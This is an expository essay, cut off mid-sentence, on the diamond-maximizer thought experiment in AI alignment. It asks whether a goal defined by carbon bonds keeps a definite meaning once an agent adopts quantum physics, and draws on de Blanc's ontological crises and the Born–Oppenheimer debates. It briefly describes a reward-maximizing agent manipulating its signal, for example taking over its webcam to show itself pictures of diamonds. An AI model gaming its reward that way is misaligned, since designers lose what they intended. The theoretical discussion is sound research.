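# Whether a goal defined by chemical bonds has a unique meaning in quantum physics

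## The goal of making diamond

The diamond maximizer is a thought experiment in AI alignment, the field that studies how to build artificial agents that pursue what their designers intend. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who led research at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), described it in *Diamond maximizer* (2015), an article on Arbital, a website he started to explain topics in AI safety. He asked for a description of a computer program that, on a powerful enough machine, would create about as much diamond as any agent physically could. The exercise is meant to isolate one difficulty. An agent that learns will revise its picture of what the world consists of, and a goal written in terms of the old picture may have no clear meaning in the new one.

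Diamond is a good test case because chemists describe it in terms of atoms and bonds, but neither is a basic term in quantum mechanics, the theory physicists use for matter at that scale. An agent that first models the world in chemical terms and later switches to quantum mechanics has to work out what, if anything, its goal now refers to.

### Why diamond

Human values are hard to write down, and an attempt to give them to a machine could fail for many reasons. Yudkowsky wanted a goal simple enough to remove that complication, and diamond can be defined in a sentence. If nobody can say how to make an agent pursue even that goal, the complexity of human values cannot be the whole problem. In theory, a precisely defined goal should also avoid what Yudkowsky calls unforeseen maximums, which are states of the world that score highest under the written rule although nobody wanted them.

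The thought experiment assumes away other obstacles. The agent has unlimited computing power. In the simplest version, the "unreflective" diamond maximizer, its processor is separate from the world it acts on, so it need not reason about itself as a physical object. It meets no other agents like itself, which removes the puzzles that arise when agents predict one another's choices. Yudkowsky thought it plausible that the main remaining difficulty is ontology identification, the problem of linking a goal to the right things in a world model whose form the designers do not know in advance.

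Some readers doubted that diamond is an easy case. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, commented under the article that he was "skeptical that it's much easier than what we really care about". Unsigned comments under a companion article, Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, go further and call the puzzle an artifact of the toy example. On this view, diamond is so easy to describe that people are tempted to write the description into the agent by hand, which is a dead end for any real goal. An agent could instead learn from its perceptions what a word refers to, and its beliefs about the referent would change with its beliefs about physics. This is a fair criticism of hand-coding, but it doesn't settle what there is to learn, since an agent that learns the word "bond" from chemists also learns any disagreement they have about it.

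### The definition

Yudkowsky counts as a carbon atom any nucleus with six protons and any number of neutrons, bound by the strong force (the force that holds nuclei together). The amount of diamond is the number of carbon atoms covalently bonded to exactly four other carbon atoms. The agent scores a whole history of the universe by the total time that carbon atoms spend in that condition. "Time" here means Minkowskian interval, a quantity from relativity theory; for an atom it is the time that a clock travelling with the atom would show. In symbols:

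U = Σᵢ ∫ [nᵢ(τ) = 4] dτ

Here i runs over all carbon nuclei, τ is the time on a clock that travels with nucleus i, and nᵢ(τ) is the number of other carbon atoms bonded to it at that time. The square bracket equals 1 when the condition inside it holds and 0 otherwise. A one-carat (0.2-gram) diamond contains about 10²² carbon atoms, so it adds about 10²² atom-years to the score every year. Its surface atoms add nothing because they lack a full set of carbon neighbours.

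Much of this definition is unambiguous. Counting protons settles which nuclei are carbon. Arbital gives the example of an agent that has just discovered neutrons and wonders whether carbon-14, which has two more neutrons than the common form, is the sort of carbon it cares about. The definition includes carbon-14 because it allows "any number of neutrons". The restriction to carbon excludes silicon, germanium and tin, which share diamond's pattern of four neighbours per atom, according to a blog of the American Mathematical Society. Requiring four carbon neighbours excludes graphite, in which each atom has three. The article originally had "exactly three", and Yudkowsky corrected it after a reader named Malcolm Ocean asked, "Shouldn't this be four?"

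The weak point is nᵢ, because counting an atom's bonds requires a bond criterion, a rule that takes a physical state and lists the pairs of atoms bonded in it. Yudkowsky doesn't supply one. He leaves the reader to decide precisely what "bound" means and how much of a quantum system's state is bound (he speaks of its "measure", roughly the share of the total probability). He thinks "any crisp definition will do", provided we can be confident that whatever scores highest under it is something people would recognise as diamond.

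This claim is larger than its place in the article suggests. It assumes that at least one crisp definition exists, and it implies that if there are several, the agent can choose any safe one and still make diamond.

### From a list of atoms to a quantum state

A utility function is a rule that gives each possible state or history of the world a number, which the agent tries to make as large as possible. The agent cannot apply the rule to the world directly. It applies the rule to its world model, an internal description of what exists and how it changes. The kinds of things in that model, such as atoms, fields or people, make up its ontology. (Philosophers also use the word for the study of what exists. Pärnpuu (2016), in *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, warns against confusing the two senses.)

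In the easiest case, the goal and the agent's model use the same terms. Arbital describes a deliberately unrealistic agent whose memory holds a token for every atom, with the integer 6 standing for carbon. Each token is followed by a list of the atoms it is bonded to. A carbon atom counts as diamond if its list contains exactly four other 6s, and a short program can count such atoms. The program doesn't need a rule for deciding which atoms are bonded, because the memory already lists the bonds.

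The goal becomes harder to interpret when the agent learns more physics. De Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) imagines an agent whose goal is to keep a region of space at a given temperature, which it understands as the movement of atoms. De Blanc writes that in a quantum picture atoms "are not clearly-defined objects", and the agent's new ontology may not mention them at all. Soares and Fallenstein's *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (2014), a research agenda from MIRI, describes the same difficulty using the goal of making diamond. Its agent's hypotheses about the world are computer programs, and finding the atoms in a program that runs an atomic model of physics is a very different task from finding them in one that models quantum physics. Redefining the terms of a utility function after such a change, so that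 it still values the same things in the world, is called utility rebinding.

Arbital distinguishes two kinds of ignorance that can get in the way. The designers may not know what diamond is ultimately made of, or they may know this but be unable to find diamond inside the agent's model. Even if the physics were complete and every line of the model were open to inspection, someone would still have to decide which pairs of atoms count as bonded.

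An atom consists of a small, positively charged nucleus and much lighter, negatively charged electrons around it. In *The Atom and the Molecule* (1916), the American chemist Gilbert Lewis divided the atom into a kernel, which ordinary chemical changes do not alter, and an outer shell, which tends to hold eight electrons. He assumed that the shells of two atoms can interpenetrate, and he described the chemical bond as a pair of electrons that two atoms share. Irving Langmuir later introduced the term "covalent bond", according to the Science History Institute's *Gilbert Newton Lewis*. Carbon has four electrons in its outer shell, so it reaches eight by sharing one pair with each of four neighbours. In this picture, "bonded to exactly four others" is about as definite as a goal can be. Lewis also had good evidence for the picture. Among tens of thousands of known compounds of the elements he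 treated, he could name only a few with an odd number of outer electrons, and all of those were highly reactive.

Quantum mechanics has no such countable pairs. It describes a molecule or crystal by a wavefunction, which depends on the positions of all the nuclei and electrons together and gives the probability of finding them in any particular arrangement. The Hamiltonian, the mathematical operator for the system's total energy, determines which states are possible and how they change. For ordinary matter, to a very good approximation, it contains only the particles' kinetic energy and the electrical attraction and repulsion between them. It has no term for bonds. Electrons are also all identical, so there is no fact about which two make up a particular pair. One can compute the electron density, the average number of electrons per unit volume at each point. It peaks at the nuclei, is lower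 between them, and thins out with no sharp edge anywhere.

### Three questions about the goal, and two ways for it to be ambiguous

Once someone has translated the diamond goal into quantum terms, one can ask of it:

- Does it have any referent, that is, does it pick out anything in the world?
- Does it have only one?
- Is that referent the intended one, even when a very capable agent pushes the score as high as it will go?

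A goal's definition can have no referent, more than one, or the wrong one. A rule that looks for type-6 tokens in a model without any has no referent, so every future scores zero. Two bond criteria might agree about every stone a jeweller sells but disagree about a bond stretched halfway to breaking, in which case the goal has two referents that mostly overlap. The "exactly three" version of the definition was no more ambiguous than the corrected one, but it described the wrong material.

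Yudkowsky's proviso about unforeseen maximums belongs to the third question, where the agent's strength matters. A weak agent with a diamond press will make ordinary diamond under any sensible criterion, but a strong one will consider every arrangement of matter it can bring about, including those that chemists have had no reason to classify. Some later work has a less demanding goal. *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem*, a proposal for training an agent to value diamonds, includes a note from December 2022 that it does not aim at a diamond maximizer, and that the difference is important.

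The second question can get a negative answer in two ways, and they correspond to the two things that Yudkowsky leaves to the reader.

The physical state may contain no definite arrangement of atoms, because quantum mechanics allows superpositions, states that combine several arrangements without singling one out. Seifert, in *Philosophy of Chemistry*, discusses the case of optical isomers, molecules that have the same atoms and the same kinds of bonds but are mirror images of each other. Quantum mechanics predicts that their lowest-energy state is a superposition of the two structures, although chemists only ever observe one or the other. If a piece of carbon were in a superposition of arrangements with different atoms as neighbours, there would be no single arrangement to which a bond criterion could apply. One could apply the criterion to each arrangement and weight the results by probability,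 which is presumably what the remark about "measure" refers to, but one would first need to know how to divide the state into arrangements. The isomers are a less serious case because a molecule and its mirror image have the same list of bonds, so the count nᵢ is the same for both.

Alternatively, every nucleus may have a definite position and the electron density a known value at every point, while several bond criteria still give different lists of bonded pairs. Philosophers of chemistry disagree about what kind of thing a bond is. Chemistry World's *A familiar concept that’s difficult to define* contrasts a structural conception, which allows straightforward realism about bonds, with an energetic one, on which talk of bonds refers to energy changes between states of whole molecules. Someone who holds the energetic view can reject individual bonds or treat bonding as a property of the whole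 molecule. Either would leave nᵢ, a count of one atom's bonds, without an obvious meaning.

The two failures need different remedies. Explaining why we observe definite arrangements would not settle which bond criterion to use, and agreeing on a criterion would not produce a definite arrangement where there is none. Hendry (2016) gives a reason from within chemistry to treat the failures separately. In *Structure as Abstraction*, he argues that bond structure and geometrical structure are distinct notions, neither of which reduces to the other.

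More computing power would not help with the choice of a bond criterion either. In 1929 the physicist Paul Dirac wrote that the laws behind "the whole of chemistry" were "completely known", and that the only difficulty was that the equations were too complicated to solve. Seifert quotes this passage as the classic statement of physics' claim on chemistry. The diamond maximizer has unlimited computing power, so it can calculate the wavefunction of any piece of carbon. Even if Dirac was right, it would still need a bond criterion, because the equations do not contain one.

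## Translating a utility function from one world model to another

When an agent replaces its theory of physics, its goal may no longer apply to anything in its world model. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis. The agent's utility function is defined over the states of the old ontology, or the objects in it, and may be undefined for the states of the new one. Until the agent resolves the crisis, it cannot plan, because it cannot tell a good outcome from a bad one. The agent with the temperature goal, for instance, can no longer calculate its utility once its model contains no atoms.

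The agent could avoid the problem by caring only about its own sensory inputs, since these stay the same whatever it comes to believe about physics. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent with unlimited computing power, does this by maximizing a reward signal that it receives as an input. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because the signal is only a proxy for what the designers want, and the agent may learn to manipulate it. Similarly, Arbital argues that an agent that wants to see pictures of diamonds will build a machine that takes over its webcam and shows it such pictures. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) extends AIXI to a general class of utility functions, but these still apply to histories of the agent's actions and inputs, not to the number of carbon atoms in the world.

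### De Blanc's method

De Blanc instead proposes translating the old utility function into the new model. The method works on finite state models, which have a fixed number of states that the agent cannot observe directly. At each time step the agent acts, and the model moves to a new state with a probability that depends on the action and the previous state. The agent then receives a signal whose probability depends only on the new state. A model consists of one table of transition probabilities for each action a, written Tᵃ, and one table of signal probabilities, written A. The subscript 0 marks the old model and 1 the new one.

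The translation uses a map φ from new states to old ones. The map is stochastic: for each new state y it gives a probability φ(x | y) for every old state x. The utility of a new state is the average utility of the old states it maps to:

U′(y) = Σₓ φ(x | y) U(x)

De Blanc writes this as U ∘ φ (U composed with φ). The difficulty is choosing φ. De Blanc wants it to depend only on the structure of the two models, so that relabelling the states makes no difference. If the models are isomorphic, with the same structure under different labels, φ should match each state with its counterpart. If they are nearly isomorphic, φ should come close to such a matching. De Blanc expects the models to be nearly isomorphic in most cases, since both describe the same reality.

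To measure closeness, de Blanc adds a second map, ψ, from old states to new ones. (The paper calls it φ⁻¹, although it need not be a true inverse.) The maps are good to the extent that each model can simulate the other, a condition computer scientists call bisimulation. Translating a new state into the old model with φ, applying an action there, and translating the result back with ψ should give the same result as applying the action directly in the new model. The same should hold in the other direction, and states that map to each other should produce the same signals.

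The mismatch between two sets of predictions is their Kullback–Leibler divergence. If P gives outcome i the probability pᵢ and Q gives it qᵢ, then

D(P ‖ Q) = Σᵢ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / qᵢ)

This is zero when the predictions agree. It grows as Q gives less probability to outcomes that P expects, and it is infinite if Q rules out something that P allows. De Blanc adds up the divergences for every starting state and chooses φ and ψ to minimize the total:

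Σₐ [ D(T₁ᵃ ‖ ψT₀ᵃφ) + D(T₀ᵃ ‖ φT₁ᵃψ) ] + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁ψ)

(The formula in the paper has an extra matrix in each of the last two terms, which makes their dimensions disagree. The version here follows the paper's description in words.)

Early readers in the discussion thread *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents’ Value Systems by Peter de Blanc* asked why the paper uses this measure, which changes if P and Q are swapped. De Blanc sets their order by treating a model's own predictions as true and the translated ones as approximations. But he doesn't argue that this measure is better than others, and another measure could select a different φ.

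### A corridor with one more cell than expected

De Blanc's test case is an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four cells. It can step left or right, and it stays where it is if it tries to step past either end. It sees only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or at neither. Its utility function assigns 1 to the right end and 0 to every other cell. The agent then discovers that the corridor has five cells.

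No map can make the two models agree exactly, because it takes three steps to cross four cells and four steps to cross five. De Blanc's program used hill-climbing, which started from random values and kept making changes that improved the fit. The table shows the φ from the best of ten runs, with the resulting utilities. The last column adds a different goal for comparison, in which the four old cells are worth 0, 1, 2 and 3.

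| Cell in the new model | Matching cell in the old model | Utility, if only the right end counts | Utility, if each step to the right adds 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 (probability 0.503) or 3 (0.496) | 0 | about 1.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 | 1 | 3 |

The agent should still stand at the right end, which de Blanc thinks is the intuitive answer. The middle cell has no counterpart in the old model, so φ divides it almost evenly between two old cells. The division doesn't affect this goal because both old cells are worth 0. If the goal had been to stand in the second cell from the left, the agent would now value the new second cell at 1 and the middle cell at 0.503.

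The fit is only moderate. If the agent steps right from the left end, the new model predicts with certainty that it will be in cell 2. The prediction by way of the old model gives cell 2 a probability of only 0.715, with most of the rest on cell 3. This mismatch adds ln(1/0.715), or about 0.34, to the total that the program minimizes. De Blanc observes that translating a state into the other model and back nearly recovers the original. That is true of the two ends, but the middle cell returns to itself with a probability of only 0.276 and is more likely to end up as either of its neighbours.

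The best map may not be unique, even in this small example. The program found several local optima, which are solutions that no small change improves, and de Blanc reports the best of them without showing that it is the best possible. The corridor is also symmetric, so exchanging left and right throughout turns any pair of maps into another pair with exactly the same total error. The reported solution is slightly lopsided, so its mirror image is a different solution that scores equally well. This is harmless here because both solutions put all the utility on the right end. Later work on natural latents, which *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes briefly, looks for conditions under which the hidden variables of two equally predictive models must translate into one another.

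The method also requires both models to be finite and to have the same possible actions and signals, conditions that a real change of physics would not meet. A quantum model of even a small diamond is continuous and enormous. De Blanc leaves continuous models to others, calls the method ad hoc, and says it is not computationally tractable for large ontologies.

If someone could nevertheless apply the method to the diamond goal, φwould return probabilities for various lists of atoms and bonds for each quantum state. It would therefore contain a bond criterion, assigning whatever bonds best preserved the predictions of the old chemical model. A bond stretched halfway to breaking might then be like the middle cell, "bonded" with probability one half. A carbon atom with three certain bonds and this stretched one would count as half an atom of diamond. The one half would reflect the old model's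 lack of a matching state, not ignorance. Similarly, the agent in the corridor may know that it is in the middle cell, and φ returns probabilities only because the old model has no such cell.

### An agent restricted to classical atoms

De Blanc's agent accepts the new model and then looks for a translation. Other agents, such as the AIXI variant that Arbital describes, can be built so that they never accept the new model.

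AIXI's hypotheses are computer programs that predict its inputs from its actions. It gives simpler programs a higher probability before it sees any evidence. In general, nobody can look inside such a program and read off the amount of diamond. An example on Arbital is a hypothetical program that predicts well because it simulates a universe where an advanced civilization evolves, and then gives that civilization a motive to predict the agent's inputs. Any information about real diamonds would be somewhere in the civilization's thoughts.

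The variant, AIXI-atomic, allows only hypotheses that are simulated universes of classical atoms. *Ontology identification*, a tutorial version of the Arbital article, allows each universe up to 10¹⁰⁰ particles spread over up to 10⁵⁰ light-years. Since every hypothesis has the same format, one short function can count the carbon atoms with four carbon neighbours in any of them. A fixed rule converts the simulated light that reaches a simulated webcam into predictions of what the agent will see. The agent takes the action with the highest expected count.

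Now suppose the agent sees the results of quantum experiments. It cannot conclude that the world is quantum-mechanical, because its hypotheses include only universes made of classical atoms. But classical atoms can form a computer that simulates quantum physics. According to Arbital, the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence would probably be an enormous computer made of classical atoms that simulates a quantum universe and sends the results to the webcam. The agent would then try to maximize diamond in the universe outside that computer. Arbital says only that it is "not obvious" what the agent would do.

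The agent never has a reason to revise its goal, because its utility function gives a definite value to every hypothesis it can consider, before and after the quantum experiments. This is an objection to treating de Blanc's crisis as the general case. If the designers specify an agent's prior and utility function in a single ontology, the agent never abandons that ontology. It either predicts worse and worse or, if its hypotheses are rich enough, reconstructs the new physics inside the old. The utility function still applies unchanged, but it no longer refers to what the designers had in mind.

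### Why zero probability and constant utility lead to the same behaviour

Adding quantum universes to the agent's hypotheses would not be enough. Suppose the agent now believes in them, but its utility function finds no carbon tokens and returns 0 whatever happens. According to Arbital, the agent will behave just as it did when it could not believe in quantum universes.

This follows from the formula for expected utility. Let P(h) be the probability of hypothesis h, and U(h, a) the utility the agent expects from action a if h is true. One can split the total into atomic and quantum hypotheses:

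EU(a) = Σ (atomic h) P(h) U(h, a) + Σ (quantum h) P(h) U(h, a)

If the agent gives quantum worlds zero probability, the second sum disappears. Call what remains EU₁(a). If the agent gives them a total probability q but a constant utility c, the second sum equals cq for every action. The atomic hypotheses now share a probability of 1 − q instead of 1, so each of them shrinks by that factor, and the result is

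EU₂(a) = (1 − q) EU₁(a) + cq

Multiplying every score by the same positive number and then adding the same constant doesn't change which action scores highest. So the two agents choose the same action, provided that q is less than 1 and the action doesn't affect which hypothesis is true. This remains true after they see new evidence, because each hypothesis's probability changes according to how well it predicted the evidence, so the ratios among atomic hypotheses change in the same way for both agents.

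The agent's preferences are the same however small 1 − q is. If the agent thinks there is one chance in a trillion that fundamental carbon atoms exist, it will still prefer an action that yields ten units of diamond in that case to one that yields nine, and it may use up the resources of the actual world to get the tenth. *The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015) describes the same outcome for a system that learns its goal from labelled examples. The programmers write a tool that finds atoms in the system's first world model. When the system moves to a model made of protons, neutrons and electrons, the tool may find no carbon, and "tiny remaining probabilities" then dominate the system's actions. Training on examples does not remove the problem if the labels depend on a hand-written way of finding atoms.

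This is an instance of a general limit in decision theory on what choices can reveal about beliefs. *Nonstandard numbers for qualitative decision making* defines a state of the world as null if the agent is indifferent between any two options that differ only in that state. A state that the agent thinks impossible is null, and so is one in which it values every outcome equally. *The shape of incomplete preferences* makes the more general point that rescaling utility in one state has exactly the same effects as changing the agent's belief in that state. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane point out in *State-dependent utilities* that when theorems appear to recover a unique set of probabilities from an agent's preferences, the uniqueness depends on which outcomes one chooses to treat as constant.

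Someone who saw only the agent's choices could not tell whether it disbelieved in quantum physics or believed in it but had no preference among quantum worlds. In either case, the designers would have to add a rule that ranks some quantum worlds above others.

### Rebinding "carbon" and "bond"

Common sense suggests that an agent that learns nuclear physics should decide that a carbon atom is "really" a nucleus with six protons and that bonding is "really" the sharing of electrons. This is called utility rebinding, and according to Arbital, nobody has proposed a formula for it. The first replacement is more useful because a program can count protons. The second only repeats Lewis's description of a bond and doesn't determine which pairs of atoms are bonded.

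Even "carbon" is ambiguous if whoever wrote the goal had never heard of neutrons. Yudkowsky's definition covers carbon-14 because it mentions neutrons. Someone who knew only about atoms would have written "carbon", and the agent would later have to choose between "six protons" and "six protons and six neutrons". Carbon-14 forms the same kinds of bonds as ordinary carbon but is somewhat heavier, and the old concept doesn't specify whether chemical behaviour or weight matters more. (The tutorial calls carbon-14 the second most common form, but that is carbon-13, which makes up about 1 percent of natural carbon and raises the same question.) An old model that treats carbon-14 as carbon will predict its chemistry well, so De Blanc's method would probably count it as carbon, and predictive accuracy would then determine what the agent values.

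Arbital compares the carbon-14 case to the question of whether a chimpanzee is a person, meaning whether we should care about it a great deal. People may agree on every fact about a chimpanzee's brain and still disagree about that. Redefining "person" in terms of parts of brains would settle the question without any argument for the answer. The carbon-14 case seems arbitrary rather than moral because most people don't care how many neutrons a diamond contains, but the agent has to make the same kind of choice in both cases.

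Pärnpuu argues that "ontology identification" is an umbrella term for several problems of different difficulty. One group involves a change of granularity, in which the new model describes the same things in more or less detail, as when subatomic theory replaces atomic theory. Pärnpuu divides this group into simple reductions and cases of incommensurability, where the terms of one theory have no equivalent in the other. On this scheme, the diamond goal may contain one problem of each kind, because "carbon" reduces to a count of protons, but philosophers of chemistry dispute whether "bonded" reduces to anything.

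Arbital describes two ways to make rebinding easier. The agent could have a model with several levels, in which "diamond" is primarily the hard sparkly material and secondarily an arrangement of atoms. When the lower level changed, the upper level would help identify the new description. There was no mathematical theory of such models when Yudkowsky wrote. Alternatively, the agent could ask its programmers. But it would need to find them in its new model, and if its definition of a programmer mentions carbon atoms, it would face the same problem again.

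An agent may have to rebind its goal before it discovers new physics. According to Arbital, an agent with limited computing power will revise its internal description of diamond much earlier, because it has found a more efficient one.

### Whether the composed function is the right goal

De Blanc's formula always produces a utility function for the new model, but Colthurst (2013) objects that this function may not be what the agent "really wants". Suppose the agent believes its world is a line of positions numbered 0 to 9, each worth its own number. It then discovers a hundred positions, 0 to 99, ten for each old one. The obvious map drops the last digit, so positions 40 to 49 are all worth 4, and utility rises only once every ten positions. An agent that wanted to reach the end of the line would stop at position 90, because the last nine steps gain it nothing. Colthurst thinks the agent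 should have a smooth function, such as one tenth of the position.

A reply under the essay points out that de Blanc's φ is stochastic, so it can average the utilities of neighbouring states and turn a sharp step into a gradual change. In the corridor example, with one point for each step to the right, the middle cell gets 1.5, halfway between its neighbours. But this averaging comes from trying to match the two models' predictions, and it would be the same for an agent whose goal had a sharp threshold. The diamond goal has one, since an atom counts in full with four carbon neighbours and not at all with three. Someone has to decide whether the score should fall gradually or all at once as the fourth bond weakens, and the accuracy of the old model's predictions doesn't help with that decision.

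Colthurst proposes giving the agent preferences about utility functions, which the essay calls meta-preferences. Among all the functions whose average over the matching new states equals the old utility, the agent would choose the one it considered most plausible in advance, perhaps because it was smooth, symmetric or simple. This rightly leaves the decision to the designers, who, as Colthurst says, have to supply good meta-preferences as well as a good initial goal.

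*An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* goes further and denies that utility has to be a function of complete physical states. It sketches a framework named after Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker, in which an agent assigns value directly to propositions, and "there is a diamond here" can be as basic as any statement about quarks. Such an agent would not need to redefine its goal when its physics changed. A review appended to the essay calls this a hint of a solution at best, because the essay doesn't specify what language the agent's propositions are in or how the agent revises their values. The diamond goal faces a further difficulty, because to choose between two quantum states, the agent must know how likely each is to contain four-bonded carbon. If it cares only about bonds, the value of a quantum state y is Σₓ P(x | y) U(x), where x ranges over lists of bonds. This is de Blanc's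 formula with P in place of φ, so the bond criterion is now part of the agent's beliefs.

Colthurst also doubts that the agent needs to construct φ, because evidence strong enough to make a scientist adopt a new theory usually shows how that theory relates to the old one. Special relativity, for instance, restricted velocities to less than the speed of light and explained how to combine them.

A new theory may offer more than one way to translate an old concept. *Ontological Crises* (2018), a blog post, criticizes the usual examples because it is moderately obvious how people would want to resolve them. Relativity also provides examples where the resolution is not obvious. Suppose an agent wants people to be happy for as long as possible. Relativity has two successors to the old notion of time: the time on a clock that travels with a person, and the time on a clock that stays at home. They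 agree at everyday speeds. But a fast traveller's happiness lasts longer by the clock at home, so an agent that uses that clock has a reason to send happy people off at nearly the speed of light. Physics relates both clocks to the old notion of time but doesn't determine which one the goal was about. Yudkowsky's definition of the diamond goal avoids this ambiguity by specifying the clock that travels with the atom.

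The diamond goal is in a similar position under quantum mechanics. Nuclei still appear as particles in the Hamiltonian, so there is an obvious map for "carbon", but there isn't one for "bonded". Before anyone can choose a map for "bonded", they need to derive an arrangement of atoms from the theory to apply it to.

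## Whether quantum mechanics gives atoms a definite arrangement

A bond criterion requires nuclei that have positions, or at least probable positions. Chemists assign a molecule one arrangement of atoms, but its wavefunction spreads the probability over many. In the 1970s the quantum chemists Guy Woolley and Brian Sutcliffe argued that this single arrangement does not follow from quantum mechanics, and chemists and philosophers still disagree whether they were right.

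### One Hamiltonian for many molecules

A molecule's full Hamiltonian has five terms. In a slightly condensed version of the form given by Lombardi, Fortin and colleagues (2025), in *What are we talking about when we discuss the Born-Oppenheimer approximation?*, it is

H = Σₖ Pₖ²/2Mₖ + Σᵢ pᵢ²/2m + K Σ(k<l) ZₖZₗ/|Rₖ − Rₗ| + K Σ(i<j) 1/|rᵢ − rⱼ| − K Σₖ Σᵢ Zₖ/|rᵢ − Rₖ|

P, M, R and Z are the momentum, mass, position and number of protons of each nucleus, and p, m and r are the momentum, mass and position of each electron. K is e²/4πε₀, which sets the strength of the electrical force. The first two terms are the kinetic energies of the nuclei and the electrons. The others are the energies of repulsion between nuclei, repulsion between electrons, and attraction between nuclei and electrons. The positions and momenta are operators, not numbers, so the formula doesn't specify where any nucleus is.

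Isomers are molecules made of the same atoms connected differently. Franklin and Seifert use the example of C₈H₈ in *The Problem of Molecular Structure Just Is The Measurement Problem*. Atoms in these numbers can form cubane, with a carbon atom at each corner of a cube, or styrene, with six carbon atoms in a ring and two in a side chain. Cubane has twelve bonded pairs of carbon atoms and styrene has eight. Both consist of eight carbon nuclei, eight hydrogen nuclei and 56 electrons, so they have the same Hamiltonian.

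A second problem comes from symmetry. The Hamiltonian stays the same if one rotates the whole molecule, reflects it in a mirror or swaps two identical nuclei. Its energy eigenstates, the states of definite energy in which an undisturbed molecule can remain indefinitely, have the same symmetries. In any energy eigenstate of an isolated hydrogen chloride molecule, for example, the average separation of charge is zero, even though hydrogen chloride has a positive end and a negative end, which helps to explain why it is an acid.

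The symmetry problem affects the diamond goal less than it affects most of chemistry. Reflecting a crystal, rotating it or relabelling its nuclei leaves the list of bonds intact, so the diamond count can be definite even when the crystal's orientation is not. Isomers are a bigger problem because their diamond counts can differ. The five carbon atoms in pentane, C₅H₁₂, form a chain, while in its isomer neopentane one carbon atom is bonded to the other four. By Yudkowsky's definition, neopentane contains one atom of diamond and pentane contains none.

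The ground state, the eigenstate of lowest energy, gives equal weight to mirror-image isomers, which have equal energies, but not to isomers in general. Writers on the subject nonetheless often describe it as a superposition of all the isomers, and Franklin and Seifert quote a 1980 paper by Claverie and Diner that calls them "equally probable". Suppose two arrangements differ in energy by D, and quantum tunnelling (passage through an energy barrier that the molecule could not classically cross) links them with strength t. If D is zero, the ground state is an equal superposition of the two, however small t is. If D is much larger than t, the higher arrangement's share is only about (t/D)². Cubane lies several electronvolts above styrene and t is minute, so the ground state contains practically no cubane.

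Chemists can nevertheless keep cubane in a jar, because a high energy barrier stops it from rearranging. The Hamiltonian allows both cubane and the molecule it would rearrange into, so what the jar contains depends on which one the chemists put there. Similarly, a planet's orbit depends on its initial position and velocity as well as on the law of gravitation. A high barrier also preserves diamond, although graphite has slightly less energy at ordinary pressure. An agent that looked for diamond in the ground state of 10²² carbon atoms would therefore find graphite.

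### Putting the nuclei in by hand

Chemists rarely solve the full equation. They use an approximation that Max Born and Robert Oppenheimer published in 1927, which exploits the fact that nuclei are much heavier than electrons (about 22,000 times heavier, for carbon) and move much more slowly. The modern version goes as follows:

1. Drop the nuclei's kinetic energy and replace their position operators with chosen numbers, as if someone had clamped them in place.
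2. Calculate the electrons' state and energy for that arrangement.
3. Repeat this for other arrangements, to obtain a "potential energy surface" that gives the energy for each set of nuclear positions.
4. Restore the nuclei's kinetic energy and treat them as quantum particles moving on this surface.

Each stable isomer is a valley in the surface. Chemists could in principle map the whole surface, but Franklin and Seifert point out that those who want to describe styrene start by placing the nuclei close to their known positions in styrene.

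Lombardi and colleagues object to the first step, arguing that fixing the nuclei's positions is a separate, classical assumption. Letting the nuclear masses grow without limit does not justify it, because this removes the nuclei's kinetic energy but leaves their positions as operators. The resulting Hamiltonian has no bound states, so it describes no stable molecules. They are responding to Nick Huggett, James Ladyman and Karim Thébault, who argued in 2024 that the clamped nuclei are a purely formal device. Both sides agree that the final wavefunctions are fully quantum-mechanical.

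The formal reading has considerable support. *Many Electrons, One Determinant* (2026), a textbook-style account, distinguishes clamping the nuclei from the Born–Oppenheimer approximation, and relates the two by expanding the exact wavefunction in the complete set of clamped-nuclei states. The expansion doesn't favour any one arrangement. The review *Emergence* (2025) adds that for most small molecules the approximation agrees well with solutions of the full equation, so it is hard to argue that clamping creates the structure. But the choice of valley comes from outside the equation, and the symmetry problem remains because it concerns the full Hamiltonian.

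### Structure without fixed nuclei

A more direct test is to solve the full equation and look for a structure in the result. Cafiero and Adamowicz did this for H₃⁺, three hydrogen nuclei held together by two electrons, in *Molecular structure in non-Born-Oppenheimer quantum mechanics*. They calculated the average distances between nuclei, but because the nuclei are identical, every pair has the same average distance, whether the structure is an equilateral triangle or a straight line. They could confirm the triangle only by replacing the nuclei with three different isotopes of hydrogen. Mátyus and three colleagues later recovered parts of the classical structure from full wavefunctions in *Extracting elements of molecular structure from the all-particle wave function* (2011).

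Lang, Cezar and colleagues (2024), in *Quantum Definition of Molecular Structure*, solved the problem of identical nuclei by sampling whole arrangements instead of averaging distances separately. They studied D₃⁺, the version of H₃⁺ made with deuterium (heavy hydrogen). Starting from a lopsided arrangement, their program took three million random steps through the possible positions of all five particles, visiting each region in proportion to its probability. They kept 30,000 snapshots and measured how closely any two matched after the best rotation. A clustering algorithm then picked out the most typical snapshot, an almost perfect equilateral triangle with sides of 1.69 bohr (0.89 ångström). The Born–Oppenheimer approximation gives 1.65 bohr.

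In this approach, a molecular structure is a "sufficiently compact high-probability region" of possible arrangements. The user decides how compact is sufficient and chooses the number of clusters. Lang and colleagues chose one cluster and found that the snapshots rarely differed much from the triangle. A physics blog post, *The emergence of molecular structure from quantum theory* (2026), concludes that structure can be predicted from quantum theory in practice and not just in principle. This is fair for D₃⁺, and the triangle matches experiment. But D₃⁺ has no competing isomer, and Lang and colleagues say it is still an open problem why a molecule with two mirror-image forms is always found in one of them.

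### Reduction and strong emergence

Miller, in *Chemical Reduction and Quantum Interpretation*, distinguishes epistemic reduction, of chemical theories to physical ones, from ontological reduction, of chemical properties, powers and entities to physical ones. Ontological reduction could hold even if nobody could ever derive the chemical theories from the physical ones. Strong emergence, the view that lower-level physics alone does not fix some higher-level properties, contradicts ontological reduction.

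Hendry defends strong emergence using a distinction between two kinds of Hamiltonian. His argument runs roughly as follows:

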